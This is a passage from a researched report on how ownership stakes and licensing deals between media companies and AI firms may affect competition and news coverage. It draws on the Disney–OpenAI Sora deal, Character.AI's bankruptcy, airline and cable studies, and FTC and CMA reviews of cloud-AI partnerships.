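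Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in late 2025, so Disney's $1 billion would have bought only roughly 0.2% of it. Disney would therefore have gained by refusing to license a rival video generator only if the refusal raised OpenAI's value by more than $500 for every dollar of fees Disney lost. The warrants would have lowered the $500 threshold, but neither company said how many there were.

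Disney's shares would have made little difference to OpenAI's rivals at first, because the licence was exclusive for part of its three years. Iger discussed the deal on television the same day, so the companies evidently weren't worried about how a competition authority would view the exclusivity.

In the agreement, OpenAI also promised age-appropriate policies, controls against illegal or harmful content, and respect for people's rights over their own voice and likeness. It had already paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025, after his daughter complained that people were using them to demean him. Disney had a good commercial reason to enforce the promises where its own characters were concerned, since a violent or obscene video of Mickey Mouse could damage the brand, but it had much less reason to spend effort protecting the King family.

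### How the deal ended

On the evening of Monday 23 March, people from Disney and OpenAI met to work on a project linked to Sora. Half an hour after the meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora, according to the Reuters report carried in BusinessWorld's *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*. One person familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull". Two others said the deal had never closed and no money had changed hands. Nerdist's *Disney Pulls Out of OpenAI Deal Amid Sora Shut-Down* says instead that Disney withdrew, but it cites no one with knowledge of the events, whereas Reuters cites several.

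OpenAI announced the decision publicly on 24 March. The Sora app was due to close on 26 April and the service for software developers on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Sora used a lot of computing power, which left other teams at OpenAI with less, and the company wanted to concentrate on coding tools and corporate customers.

Either side could probably have withdrawn at little cost. Everything in the December announcement was subject to definitive agreements and approval by the companies' boards, so Disney had been preparing a product based on a deal it had not finished negotiating. Reuters' sources did not mention compensation.

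Shares or warrants in OpenAI would have outlasted Sora, unlike a royalty on Sora's sales. They might have gained value, because OpenAI was shutting down a costly product to use its computers more profitably. If the deal had closed in February, Disney might have lost its video product and still made money, depending on the warrants' conditions.

In March, the two companies were still discussing other ways to work together or invest in each other. 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information, describes talks in October 2026 between OpenAI and a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers. The start-up's founders are the veteran Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former head Bill Peebles, and Sujay Jaswa, once finance chief of Dropbox. It would adapt Sora and sell it as a professional tool. OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up,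 making the AI developer a part-owner of a company that sells to the film studios.

### Disney's treatment of other AI firms

Disney granted OpenAI a licence while it was suing or threatening several other AI companies. In June 2025, Disney and the film studio Universal (a separate company from Universal Music Group) sued the image generator Midjourney for copyright infringement. Shortly before announcing the OpenAI deal, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter alleging that Google had trained models on Disney's works and used them in its services without permission. Iger said of Google that "the ball is in their court".

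This looks a bit like 2006, when the labels licensed YouTube and Universal sued YouTube's competitors. Here too, the stake may not explain the legal action. Disney sued Midjourney six months before it announced any investment in OpenAI, and it had an obvious grievance against anyone who used its characters without paying. If the planned stake influenced the letter to Google, Disney should have become less aggressive towards Google after March 2026, when it no longer expected to own part of OpenAI. Disney's conduct after that date is better evidence of its motive than the letter.

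Disney had more extensive dealings with Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, many of them invented by users. In 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter about chatbots based on Disney characters. Iger said Character.AI fixed the problem soon afterwards. In September 2026 Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer, and he started on 2 October. Ten days later Character.AI filed for bankruptcy (Lang, 2026, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*). It was facing lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had caused psychological harm, including to teenagers who died by suicide.

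Disney also took most of the staff. *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that 66 of the 86 employees left for Disney before the bankruptcy. *Disney’s Bid Includes Job Offers for at Least 60 Character.AI Workers* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the job offers as part of Disney's bid for the company's assets.

Disney made that $20 million bid as the "stalking horse", the bidder whose offer sets the minimum in a bankruptcy auction. State attorneys general objected that the process favoured Disney over other buyers, but the judge approved the auction rules on 4 November. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the sale of users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Disney's bid did not include the data or the chatbot platform.

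The company named the auction's two winners on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition gets the platform, excluding the accounts of users under 18, for a little over $32 million. Disney gets "certain Company claims" and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology for the $20 million it first offered. The court had set a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

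If the court approves, Disney will get most of the people who built the chatbot platform and the right to use some of the same technology, but no ownership of the platform or share of its future profits. Google made a similar deal in 2024, when it hired Character.AI's founders and took a non-exclusive licence. Counting equity stakes would miss both deals, although they probably changed Character.AI more than a small shareholder could have.

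The claims matter too, because managers of a bankrupt company, or its creditors, sometimes sue a business that hired away its staff or bought its assets cheaply just before the collapse. A business can avoid such a suit by buying the claims or getting a release. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces the court's notice of the sale, mentions releases in the order Disney wants. It also mentions a services agreement between Disney and Character.AI dated 18 September, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy. It is unclear whether the claims or releases concern Disney's own conduct. If they do, Character.AI's creditors, who may include people who say its chatbots injured them, will get nothing from Disney beyond what it pays in the sale.

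### Amazon and the film about Sam Altman

Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial* is about OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Amazon's film studio, Amazon MGM, was to release it. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and by 19 June Amazon MGM had dropped the nearly finished film, according to *Amazon Ditches Sam Altman Movie After Signing $50bn OpenAI Deal* (Walker, 2026).

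Amazon gave no reason for dropping the Sam Altman biopic, but Cheng and Loving (2026), in *Amazon Dumps Sam Altman Biopic as Big Tech Crosses a Line*, called the decision "the starkest example of Big Tech siding with business interests over creative freedom".

Amazon had a motive to drop the film. If its stake were worth the full $50 billion, a 0.1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $50 million, about what a medium-sized film costs to make. Amazon also sells OpenAI computing power, and might have wanted to avoid annoying a big customer even without a stake. But a film would have to do real harm to OpenAI's business to lower its value by even 0.1%, and a company of Amazon's size has many other reasons to drop a film. It may have expected poor ticket sales, or its lawyers may have disliked a drama about living people. Nobody has published a message or a witness's account that connects the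 decision with OpenAI, so the case for a link rests on the order of events and Amazon's silence.

The film's later history fits more than one explanation. Neon, an independent distributor, bought the worldwide rights from Amazon MGM, according to *Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI and Sam Altman movie Artificial finds a new home*. In September, Welch (2026) reported in *Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Movie 'Artificial' to World Premiere* that the New York Film Festival had since chosen the film for its programme.

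Neon plans to open *Artificial* in American cinemas on Christmas Day 2026 and in Britain and Ireland on 22 January 2027, according to *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date* (Hibbs, 2026).

If Amazon had wanted nobody to see the film, it could have kept the rights and never released it. It may only have wanted to keep its own name off the film, or to recover some of its money. The interest from Neon and the festival makes it less likely that the film was bad, though studios do drop good films that they expect to lose money. The public will probably see *Artificial* a few months late at worst, from a distributor with a smaller marketing budget. Statistical studies of owners and news coverage compare many decisions, so they are a better guide than this one case to how often ownership has this kind of effect.

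### News publishers mostly hold licences

News publishers also license their articles to some AI firms and sue others, but few seem to own shares in any. Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, Politico and Business Insider, licensed its journalism to OpenAI in December 2023 without suing first. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, did the same in May 2024. Five months later, two of its companies sued Perplexity, an AI search engine, for copying their articles.

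The New York Times first sued OpenAI and Microsoft, in December 2023. It licensed its articles and recipes to Amazon in May 2025, and sued Perplexity that December. OpenAI is therefore News Corp's partner and the Times's opponent, although both publishers object to much the same conduct by Perplexity. They may have dealt with OpenAI differently simply because they received different offers.

None of the three has announced receiving shares in an AI firm that licenses its content. The Wall Street Journal valued its owner's deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's products. The credits also tie the publisher to OpenAI, because they would be worth nothing if it switched to another AI supplier. The Times's licence reportedly brings in $20 million to $25 million a year. That is about 1% of its 2024 revenue but around 5% of its operating profit,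 assuming that supplying articles it has already published costs almost nothing.

One exception is DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail and reportedly invested in ProRata, a start-up that shares its revenue with the publishers whose work its search tool uses. In other cases, a newspaper's owner holds the shares. Jeff Bezos owns The Washington Post, has invested in Perplexity, and is a large shareholder in Amazon, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Post's accounts would not show any of those holdings, but they could still affect how its reporters cover AI, because the reporters know Bezos owns the paper.

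Publishers usually disclose these ties in a sentence within the article. The Wall Street Journal's reports on OpenAI mention News Corp's licensing partnership, and Business Insider's mention Axel Springer's. The Times notes that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft and that they deny its claims. Such notices are useful, but they rarely give the sums involved or the contract's renewal date, when a publisher would have most reason to avoid offending its partner. They also can't cover articles that an editor decided not to run.

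### Where film and news differ from music

Three companies control most of the popular recordings that a music service needs. Film is concentrated too, and anyone who wants to sell videos of Darth Vader has to deal with Disney. But a video generator can attract plenty of users without him, whereas a service for remixing famous songs is of little use without the songs. News rights are scattered among thousands of publishers. Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, so a chatbot that loses access to one newspaper can often get the same story from another. A publisher with exclusive reporting or a large archive has more to sell, which may be why the largest licences have gone to the best-known publishers.

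Foreclosure is less likely in news because a single newspaper's refusal to license its work would do little harm to a large AI developer. A newspaper with shares in one developer would therefore gain little by refusing the others. Disney's refusal would matter more to a company that sells videos of famous characters than to one that sells general video tools.

An even bigger difference is that OpenAI could close Sora because video was a side business for it, while Suno and Udio have no other business. They have to reach terms with the labels, fight them in court, or do without their music. Disney could also manage without OpenAI, since its characters already earn money from films, toys and theme parks.

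News publishers are in a weaker position than either. If a chatbot answers a reader's question with facts from an article, the publisher may lose the visit whether or not it has signed a licence. Its best alternative to a deal is to sue, which The New York Times can afford but most local newspapers cannot.

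## Statistical studies of ownership ties, competition and news coverage

Statistical studies can compare many decisions, rather than a single case such as Amazon's dropped film, but they must account for the fact that investors choose what to own. If a fund buys airline shares because it expects fares to rise, its shareholdings and fares will go up together even if the fund does nothing to raise fares. The best studies deal with this problem in different ways, and none covers AI firms.

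### Air fares and shared shareholders

The best-known research is on common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in several competing firms. At the end of 2016, American Airlines' seven largest shareholders together owned almost half of the airline, and all seven were also among the ten largest investors in Southwest. In theory, a firm with such owners competes less aggressively, because taking customers from a rival reduces the value of its owners' shares in that rival.

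Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, tested this on a 10% sample of US airline tickets from 2001 to 2014. (The final version of their paper appeared in 2018.) They treated each pair of airports as a separate market and calculated how much airline A's owners would want it to care about airline B's profits:

*w* = (sum over A's investors of *votes in A* × *shares in B*) / (sum over A's investors of *votes in A* × *shares in A*).

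Suppose a fund owns 10% of both airlines, a founder owns 10% of A alone, and the other shareholders are too small to count. Then *w* is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, so A should value a dollar of B's profit at 50 cents. The researchers then multiplied each *w* by the two airlines' market shares and added up the results for the route. If A and B each carry half the passengers and both have a *w* of 0.5, the total is 0.25, or 2,500 points on the usual scale of market concentration, where a monopoly scores 10,000. US routes averaged about that in 2014. At the time, US authorities presumed that a merger was harmful if it added more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market.

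Azar and colleagues found that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. They compared each airline's fares on a route with its fares on the same route at other times, so permanent differences between routes could not explain the result.

Because investors choose their shares, the researchers also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were a tiny part of either company's holdings, so expectations about air fares are unlikely to have motivated the purchase. The purchase increased common ownership more on some routes than on others. A comparison of those routes suggested that common ownership made fares 10% to 12% higher, and that the purchase itself added about half a percent.

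One weakness of the measure of common ownership is that it includes market shares, which depend partly on fares. An airline that cuts its fares gains passengers, and the measure changes even if no investor has bought or sold stock. In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) tested this with two artificial versions of the measure. One combined real market shares with made-up owners, and the other combined real owners with market shares held fixed at their values on a single date. Fares moved with the first version but not with the second, so the researchers concluded that market shares had produced the link between the measure and fares.

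The original researchers replied in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2022) that the second version had not really held market shares fixed. If two airlines each have half of a route and one leaves, Dennis and colleagues set the departed airline's share to zero and leave the other's at 50%. The measure of common ownership then falls to zero, even though no investor's holdings have changed. Fares probably rise at the same time because the remaining airline has no competitor on the route, and this could hide a real effect of ownership. When Azar and colleagues counted only changes in ownership among airlines that stayed on a route from one quarter to the next, fares again rose with common ownership.

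The reply seems to answer the objection about market shares, but it does less to show that large funds influence fares. The original study measured influence by votes, and Dennis and colleagues found that the link was no longer statistically significant when they assumed that investors instead exert influence by threatening to sell. They also found a much weaker link when they assumed that shareholders lose control of an airline, or their claim on its profits, while it is bankrupt. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, but this criticism is less damaging because Azar and colleagues had excluded all of those quarters in one test and got similar estimates.

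Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, report that fares rose when an airline's owners held larger stakes in its competitors, but fell when those owners held larger stakes in companies in other industries. A fund that owns shares in both airlines and hotels loses hotel profits when high fares discourage travel. On balance, shareholdings by the three biggest index fund managers were associated with lower fares.

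### Cereal prices and shared owners

The few large companies that make most American breakfast cereal also have many of the same shareholders. *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) used detailed data from shop scanners to test whether each company sets prices to maximize only its own profit or also to protect the profits of competitors that its shareholders own.

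The researchers could not see the companies' costs, but each explanation implies a figure for them. Suppose a box of cereal sells for $4. If the maker cares only about its own profit, its markup might be $1.40 and its cost $2.60. If it also protects its competitors, its markup might be $1.80 and its cost $2.20. Now suppose a big fund sells its shares in those competitors and the price stays at $4. The second explanation works only if the maker's cost happened to rise by 40 cents when the fund sold. The test favours the explanation that requires fewer such coincidences.

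The simpler explanation fitted the data better, although shared ownership would have had a large effect on prices if companies had fully acted on it. The test's main weakness is that it compares extremes. Ederer and Tecu (2025), in *Common Ownership*, point out that the data do not rule out companies giving their competitors' profits some smaller weight. This is a fair point, although Tecu has an interest in it because she also co-wrote the airline study.

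Their review covers work on start-ups, which resemble AI firms more than airlines do. Li, Liu and Taylor found that venture capital firms with shares in competing start-ups held back projects and withheld money from the start-ups that had fallen behind. Eldar and Grennan found that start-ups generally benefited from sharing an investor, mainly because shared directors passed on useful information. Both results are plausible, since an investor in two competing start-ups can help the stronger one at the expense of the weaker.

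### Owners that decide whom to supply

Record labels deal with AI firms mainly as suppliers, so studies of companies that own both a supplier and one of its customers are more relevant to them than the airline research. The closest match comes from American cable television. A cable company sells subscriptions and may also own a regional sports channel, which shows the local teams' games. If it refuses to supply the channel to satellite companies, it loses their fees but may win over subscribers who don't want to miss the games. A label with shares in a song generator faces the same kind of choice when a competing generator asks for a licence.

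In *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied the multichannel television industry from 2000 to 2010. They modelled which channels people watched, which service they subscribed to, what it charged, and how channels and distributors bargained over fees. The model let them change who owned a sports channel while keeping the teams and viewers the same. This separates the effect of ownership from the reasons a company owns a channel, but only if the model describes viewers and companies accurately.

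A cable company's ownership of a channel reduced the stacking of one company's profit margin on another's and made the cable company more likely to carry the channel, but it also gave the cable company a reason to withhold the channel from competitors or charge them more for it. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Effects of vertical mergers in multichannel TV markets*, the overall effect depended heavily on program access rules, which required cable companies to make the channels they owned available to competitors.

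For years these rules exempted channels that reached distributors by land lines instead of satellite. Comcast used the exemption to keep its Philadelphia sports channel from satellite companies, which is some evidence of what an owner does when it is free to refuse to supply competitors. Where the rules worked, viewers on average gained from joint ownership. No comparable rule makes a record label license its music to its AI partner's competitors, so that finding doesn't carry over to music.

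In a 2019 article, Crawford, Lee and colleagues noted that relatively few studies had documented foreclosure and fewer still had shown harm to consumers, but that few had shown benefits to consumers either. The small number of studies showing harm is therefore weak evidence that these ties are safe.

Chinese cinemas provide another comparison, because many belong to companies that also make or distribute films. Chen, Yi and Yu (2024) followed 423 popular films across all the country's cinemas from 2014 to 2018 and found no evidence that companies withheld their own films from competing cinemas. *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure in Media Markets* (Gil, Ho and colleagues, 2024) also found no sign of foreclosure.

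But in both studies, cinemas gave more screenings to their own company's films. Hodgson and Sun (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Vertical Foreclosure*, call this foreclosure because other companies' films got fewer screenings, especially where a cinema had little competition nearby. Even so, they estimate that joint ownership makes consumers 2.4% better off in the median market and worse off in only 7% of markets. The findings of the three studies differ more in how they label the cinemas' behaviour than in how they describe it, and each study requires an estimate of how many screenings a film would have earned on its merits.

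All three studies found that cinemas favoured their own films, but they did not find distributors withholding films in China. The equivalents in AI music would be a generator promoting songs from a label that owns part of it, and a label refusing to license a competing generator. Favouritism inside an AI product may therefore be the more likely problem, and outsiders would find it harder to notice than a refused licence.

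Most of this research concerns companies under full or majority ownership. Irizawa (2026), in *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access*, studies smaller stakes in the lithium industry, where a refinery's owner often holds part of a mine that also sells ore to other refineries. He fitted a model to data on mines and refineries from 2015 to 2024 and simulated forcing Chinese investors to sell their stakes in overseas producers. In the simulation, refineries bought about 21% more ore on the open market, but total lithium output rose by only 0.06%.

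If AI licensing worked the same way, stakes could greatly change which firms got licences without much affecting how much AI music people could buy. However, the lithium model assumes that owners have influence in proportion to their shares and use it to maximize profit, and it does not test whether they use it that way.

### Owners, advertisers and the news

Research on newspapers gives stronger reasons to expect an effect from AI deals. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 relaxed the limits on how many television stations one company could own. Gilens and Hertzman (2000), in *Corporate ownership and news bias*, compared coverage of the change in newspapers whose owners stood to gain from it with coverage in other newspapers, and found substantial differences.

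Every newspaper was covering the same law at the same time, so differences in the news itself can't explain the result. But a company that buys television stations may also be larger or more hostile to regulation than one that owns only newspapers, and that might explain it. The study also covers only one law.

Snider and Page, in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands*, examined another part of the same Act, which gave broadcasters free use of airwaves worth $11 billion to $70 billion. They too found that owners' interests affected coverage, but warned against generalising because the owners had so much at stake. Even News Corp's licence with OpenAI, reportedly the largest of its kind, is worth far less than those airwaves.

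Ownership seems to matter much less for a newspaper's general politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *What Drives Media Slant*, measured whether American newspapers used language more typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Readers' preferences explained about 20% of the differences between papers, while the owner's identity explained far less. This is compatible with the other two studies, because a newspaper chain makes more money by giving each town the politics it likes but may still interfere in the few stories that affect its profits. An owner's investment in an AI firm would probably influence coverage of that firm more than coverage of AI in general.

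Most publishers with AI deals have licensing agreements but no shares, so research on advertising may be a better guide than research on ownership. An advertiser, like an AI firm that pays for a licence, provides income that a newspaper could lose. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, found that American newspapers between 2000 and 2014 gave less coverage to car safety recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The difference was larger for severe defects.

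Recalls suit this kind of study because newspapers don't control when they happen. Readers and advertisers also want opposite things from the coverage. A carmaker is likely to advertise most where it sells many cars, and people who drive those cars want to know about the defect. Without the advertising, one would expect newspapers there to report more on the recall.

The main weakness is that carmakers choose where to advertise. If they avoid newspapers that report recalls aggressively, the newspapers that carry more of their advertising will cover recalls more gently, even when no editor has held back a story. Measuring advertising before the recall reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a newspaper may have been known for aggressive coverage for years.

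Beattie and colleagues also found less bias where newspapers competed for readers, and more where they were losing advertising to online platforms. A publisher that is short of money has more to lose by offending a company that pays it. Many publishers are now short of money, and AI licences are among their few new sources of income.

### No good study yet of AI coverage

No sound published study seems to compare how outlets with and without AI deals cover AI. The nearest research measures how often AI platforms cite publishers with and without such deals. *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an analysis by two companies, Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, of 129 million citations on seven AI platforms. Pages from publishers with OpenAI licences averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations in June 2026, compared with 6.9 for pages from other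 publishers.

The licence may not be the cause of the advantage, because OpenAI made deals with large, well-known publishers, which ChatGPT might have cited more often anyway. Publishers with Google or Perplexity licences had no comparable advantage on those companies' platforms. If an OpenAI licence does lead to more citations, a publisher that lost it could lose visibility as well as money.

Some anecdotes point the other way. According to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*, The Atlantic's technology editor called his employer's agreement with OpenAI a "devil's bargain", and an editorial director at Vox also criticised his company's deal in print. The deals therefore did not silence everyone at these two outlets. But an editor who blocked such an article would leave no public trace, and an opinion column about a licensing deal threatens OpenAI less than a long investigation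 of its safety practices.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Most stakes in AI firms are much smaller than those in the studies. Azar and colleagues ignored any shareholder with less than 0.5% of an airline, so their data would have excluded an investor with the roughly 0.2% of OpenAI that Disney planned to buy. Cable companies kept all or much of the profit when they won subscribers from a competitor, whereas a label with 2% of an AI firm would keep only two cents of each extra dollar the firm earned. The label therefore usually has little to gain from refusing a licence to one of the firm's competitors.

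The common ownership research applies better to large technology firms than to labels. Amazon has invested enough in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly, to matter to both companies. The mixed findings on venture capital firms with shares in competing start-ups probably apply to Amazon more closely than the airline results do, because large investors in start-ups often have real influence over them.

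Researchers also know much less about who owns AI firms. The airline study relied on quarterly reports that large investors must file on their shares in listed companies. Most AI developers are private, and Ederer and Tecu note that ownership data on private firms are harder to get. Licence terms are also hard to find. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list kept by a public relations trade site, carries a warning that most of its deals lack confirmation from both parties. A researcher who can't see the price a label asked for can't tell whether the label refused to grant a licence or offered one the AI firm could not afford.

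There are also very few cases to study. The music industry has only three major labels, whereas the airline study had more than a million observations. All three labels bought shares in Stability AI in the same funding round, so there is no major label without a stake to compare them with.

The newspaper findings apply best to AI firms. They don't depend on the size of a shareholding, since advertisers influenced coverage without owning shares, and researchers can read what a newspaper publishes without seeing its contracts.

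### How to test the claim directly

A study of AI coverage could copy the design of the one on car recalls. Researchers would list damaging events at AI developers that newspapers had no part in causing, such as lawsuits, security failures and critical safety reports. For each event, they would record whether each outlet covered it, at what length and how prominently. People who did not know which outlet an article came from would judge how critical it was.

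Suppose an outlet covers 60% of such events at both OpenAI and a competitor with which it has no deal. After it signs a licence with OpenAI, the figures fall to 50% for OpenAI and 58% for the competitor. Its coverage of OpenAI fell by 8 percentage points more than its coverage of the competitor. If the same comparison at outlets without deals gives a difference of 1 point, the estimated effect of the licence is a drop of 7 points. An outlet's loss of interest in AI generally would not distort this estimate, nor would a year in which OpenAI's troubles were less newsworthy for every outlet.

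Much of the necessary information already exists. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes one man's list of 99 agreements. Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) and Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price* track both lawsuits and deals. The dataset behind *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) covers news ownership in 77 countries, which would help find outlets whose parent company or proprietor has the tie. The comparison should stay within one region, because *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news is more negative in general, not just about AI.

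Publishers that already liked AI may have been more likely to sign deals with AI firms. To account for this, researchers could check whether an outlet's coverage was softening before its deal, and concentrate on newspapers whose parent company signed for all its titles without asking each newsroom. The Brazilian newspaper Folha would be an especially interesting case because it sued OpenAI and then settled with a commercial deal, so researchers could compare its coverage during the lawsuit with its coverage after the deal.

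Even a careful study would often miss small effects. Suppose 40 outlets have deals and 40 do not, and coverage varies by around 10 percentage points between outlets for unrelated reasons. The study would probably detect an effect of 6 points, but would miss an effect of 3 points about three times in four. If only five outlets had ties through shares, the study could reliably detect an effect of shares only if it were about 13 points or more. Outlets with the same owner also add less information, because one decision at head office may affect all of them.

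A similar test for music would compare the prices the major labels quoted to Stability's competitors before and after August 2026, when the labels bought their shares. Prices quoted to customers that don't compete with Stability, such as exercise apps, would show whether the labels were raising prices for everyone. Prices quoted by BMG and Believe, which Stability did not name as investors, would show whether music companies in general had started charging AI firms more. As with Spotify, the test would require licence offers that the labels have not published.

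## What competition authorities have found and what merger law covers

Competition authorities can demand contracts and internal papers that researchers rarely see. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published the best official evidence so far on incumbents' stakes in AI firms. They examined Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic. All three investors are cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. AI developers need that power much as a remixing service needs recordings, so the findings also help in thinking about record labels, although their stakes are far smaller.

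### Inside the cloud partnerships

The FTC sent compulsory orders to the five companies in January 2024, under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It demanded the agreements, documents showing how much influence each investor had, and the companies' analyses of how the deals would affect competition. The companies supplied documents until September 2024. The FTC staff's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) omits many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn that "at least one" investor had a certain right, but not which one.

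Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Amazon's and Google's shares had no voting rights, according to press reports, but contracts gave investors some influence that their shares did not. At least one investor's executives had a right to advise their AI partner, and at least one investor received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

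Some contracts limited what the developers could do with their own products. At least one developer effectively had to keep the models on its investor's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release new models first on its own service or offer better versions there to attract customers.

The developers also promised to spend much of the money they received on renting their investors' computers, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". Anthropic reportedly committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion, gets all of it back as cloud fees, and spends $2.5 billion providing the service. It has then paid $2.5 billion for shares priced at $4 billion. One investor noted that it could rent the machines to somebody else or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. A record label that accepts shares in return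 for a licence risks even less, because it has already made the recordings.

The most worrying findings are about investors' access to their partners' information. At least one investor saw its partner's weekly revenue and customer numbers, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Some companies could place engineers inside each other's teams. All three investors build AI models that compete with their partners', and one company's internal document described the risk of investors "cloning" their partners' research. Universal and Warner may not learn as much about Stability AI, but they could license or launch products that compete with its products.

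The FTC's evidence is much stronger on investors' rights than on harm to competition. Its staff collected documents only from the five companies, and wrote that judging the effect on competition would also require evidence from others in the market. They did find that one cloud provider with a stake in an AI developer had admitted in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups needing AI chips for short periods. But chips were scarce and the start-ups could not commit to long contracts, so a provider without such a stake might have turned them away too.

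The commissioners disagreed about how much the findings showed. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in an FTC press release that such partnerships could lock in developers and deprive start-ups of what they need. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication but told readers to skip the staff's discussion of possible harms, or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. That criticism of the predictions is fair, but it does not apply to the findings about contract terms. Ferguson also warned against large technology firms controlling AI developers to blunt a competitive threat. He became chairman three days after issuing the statement. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still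 described the study's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

### The UK's test of "material influence"

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether the same three partnerships counted as mergers. UK law recognises three levels of control over a company: owning a controlling interest, being able to decide its policy without one, and being able to influence its policy materially. Material influence, the lowest level, can come from votes, board seats or a supply contract on which the company depends. The CMA can review a deal that takes an investor from one level to a higher one, provided the companies are large enough in the UK.

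The Microsoft inquiry began in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes those events using internal documents. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. It then hired Altman temporarily and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and without that support he might not have returned. But OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition for his return, and Microsoft had no decisive say over the new board.

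The CMA also found an example closer to foreclosure. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product with OpenAI's standard developer service instead. The published decision does not give the reason, so it is unclear whether Microsoft stopped the collaboration. OpenAI acted more independently elsewhere, for example by making a deal with Apple and finding new investors.

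OpenAI first told the CMA during its inquiry that Microsoft could not materially influence it. By September 2024, OpenAI was citing five critical inputs that gave Microsoft leverage and giving examples of Microsoft using it. OpenAI was by then seeking more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere, so each account probably suited it at the time. Regulators therefore have good reason to prefer internal documents to what an AI firm and its investor tell them.

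In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so there was no move to a higher level of control for the CMA to review. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because AI was at an earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI became important, the legal deadline for reviewing the original investment had long passed. The CMA stressed that its decision was not a finding that the partnership was harmless.

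Critics have called the UK approach both too weak and too broad. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*, the campaign group Foxglove said the OpenAI decision showed that the government's demand for economic growth had "defanged" the CMA. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* complains that the test is so broad that almost any large technology firm's investment in an AI developer could arouse suspicion. Both criticisms can be right, because a broad test creates uncertainty for investors even if the authority never uses it against them.

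The CMA's decision on Mistral, a French AI developer, is the closest parallel to a label's small stake. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft had no board seat or special veto. Mistral also bought most of its computing power elsewhere and sold its models through several other companies. The CMA therefore found that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral.

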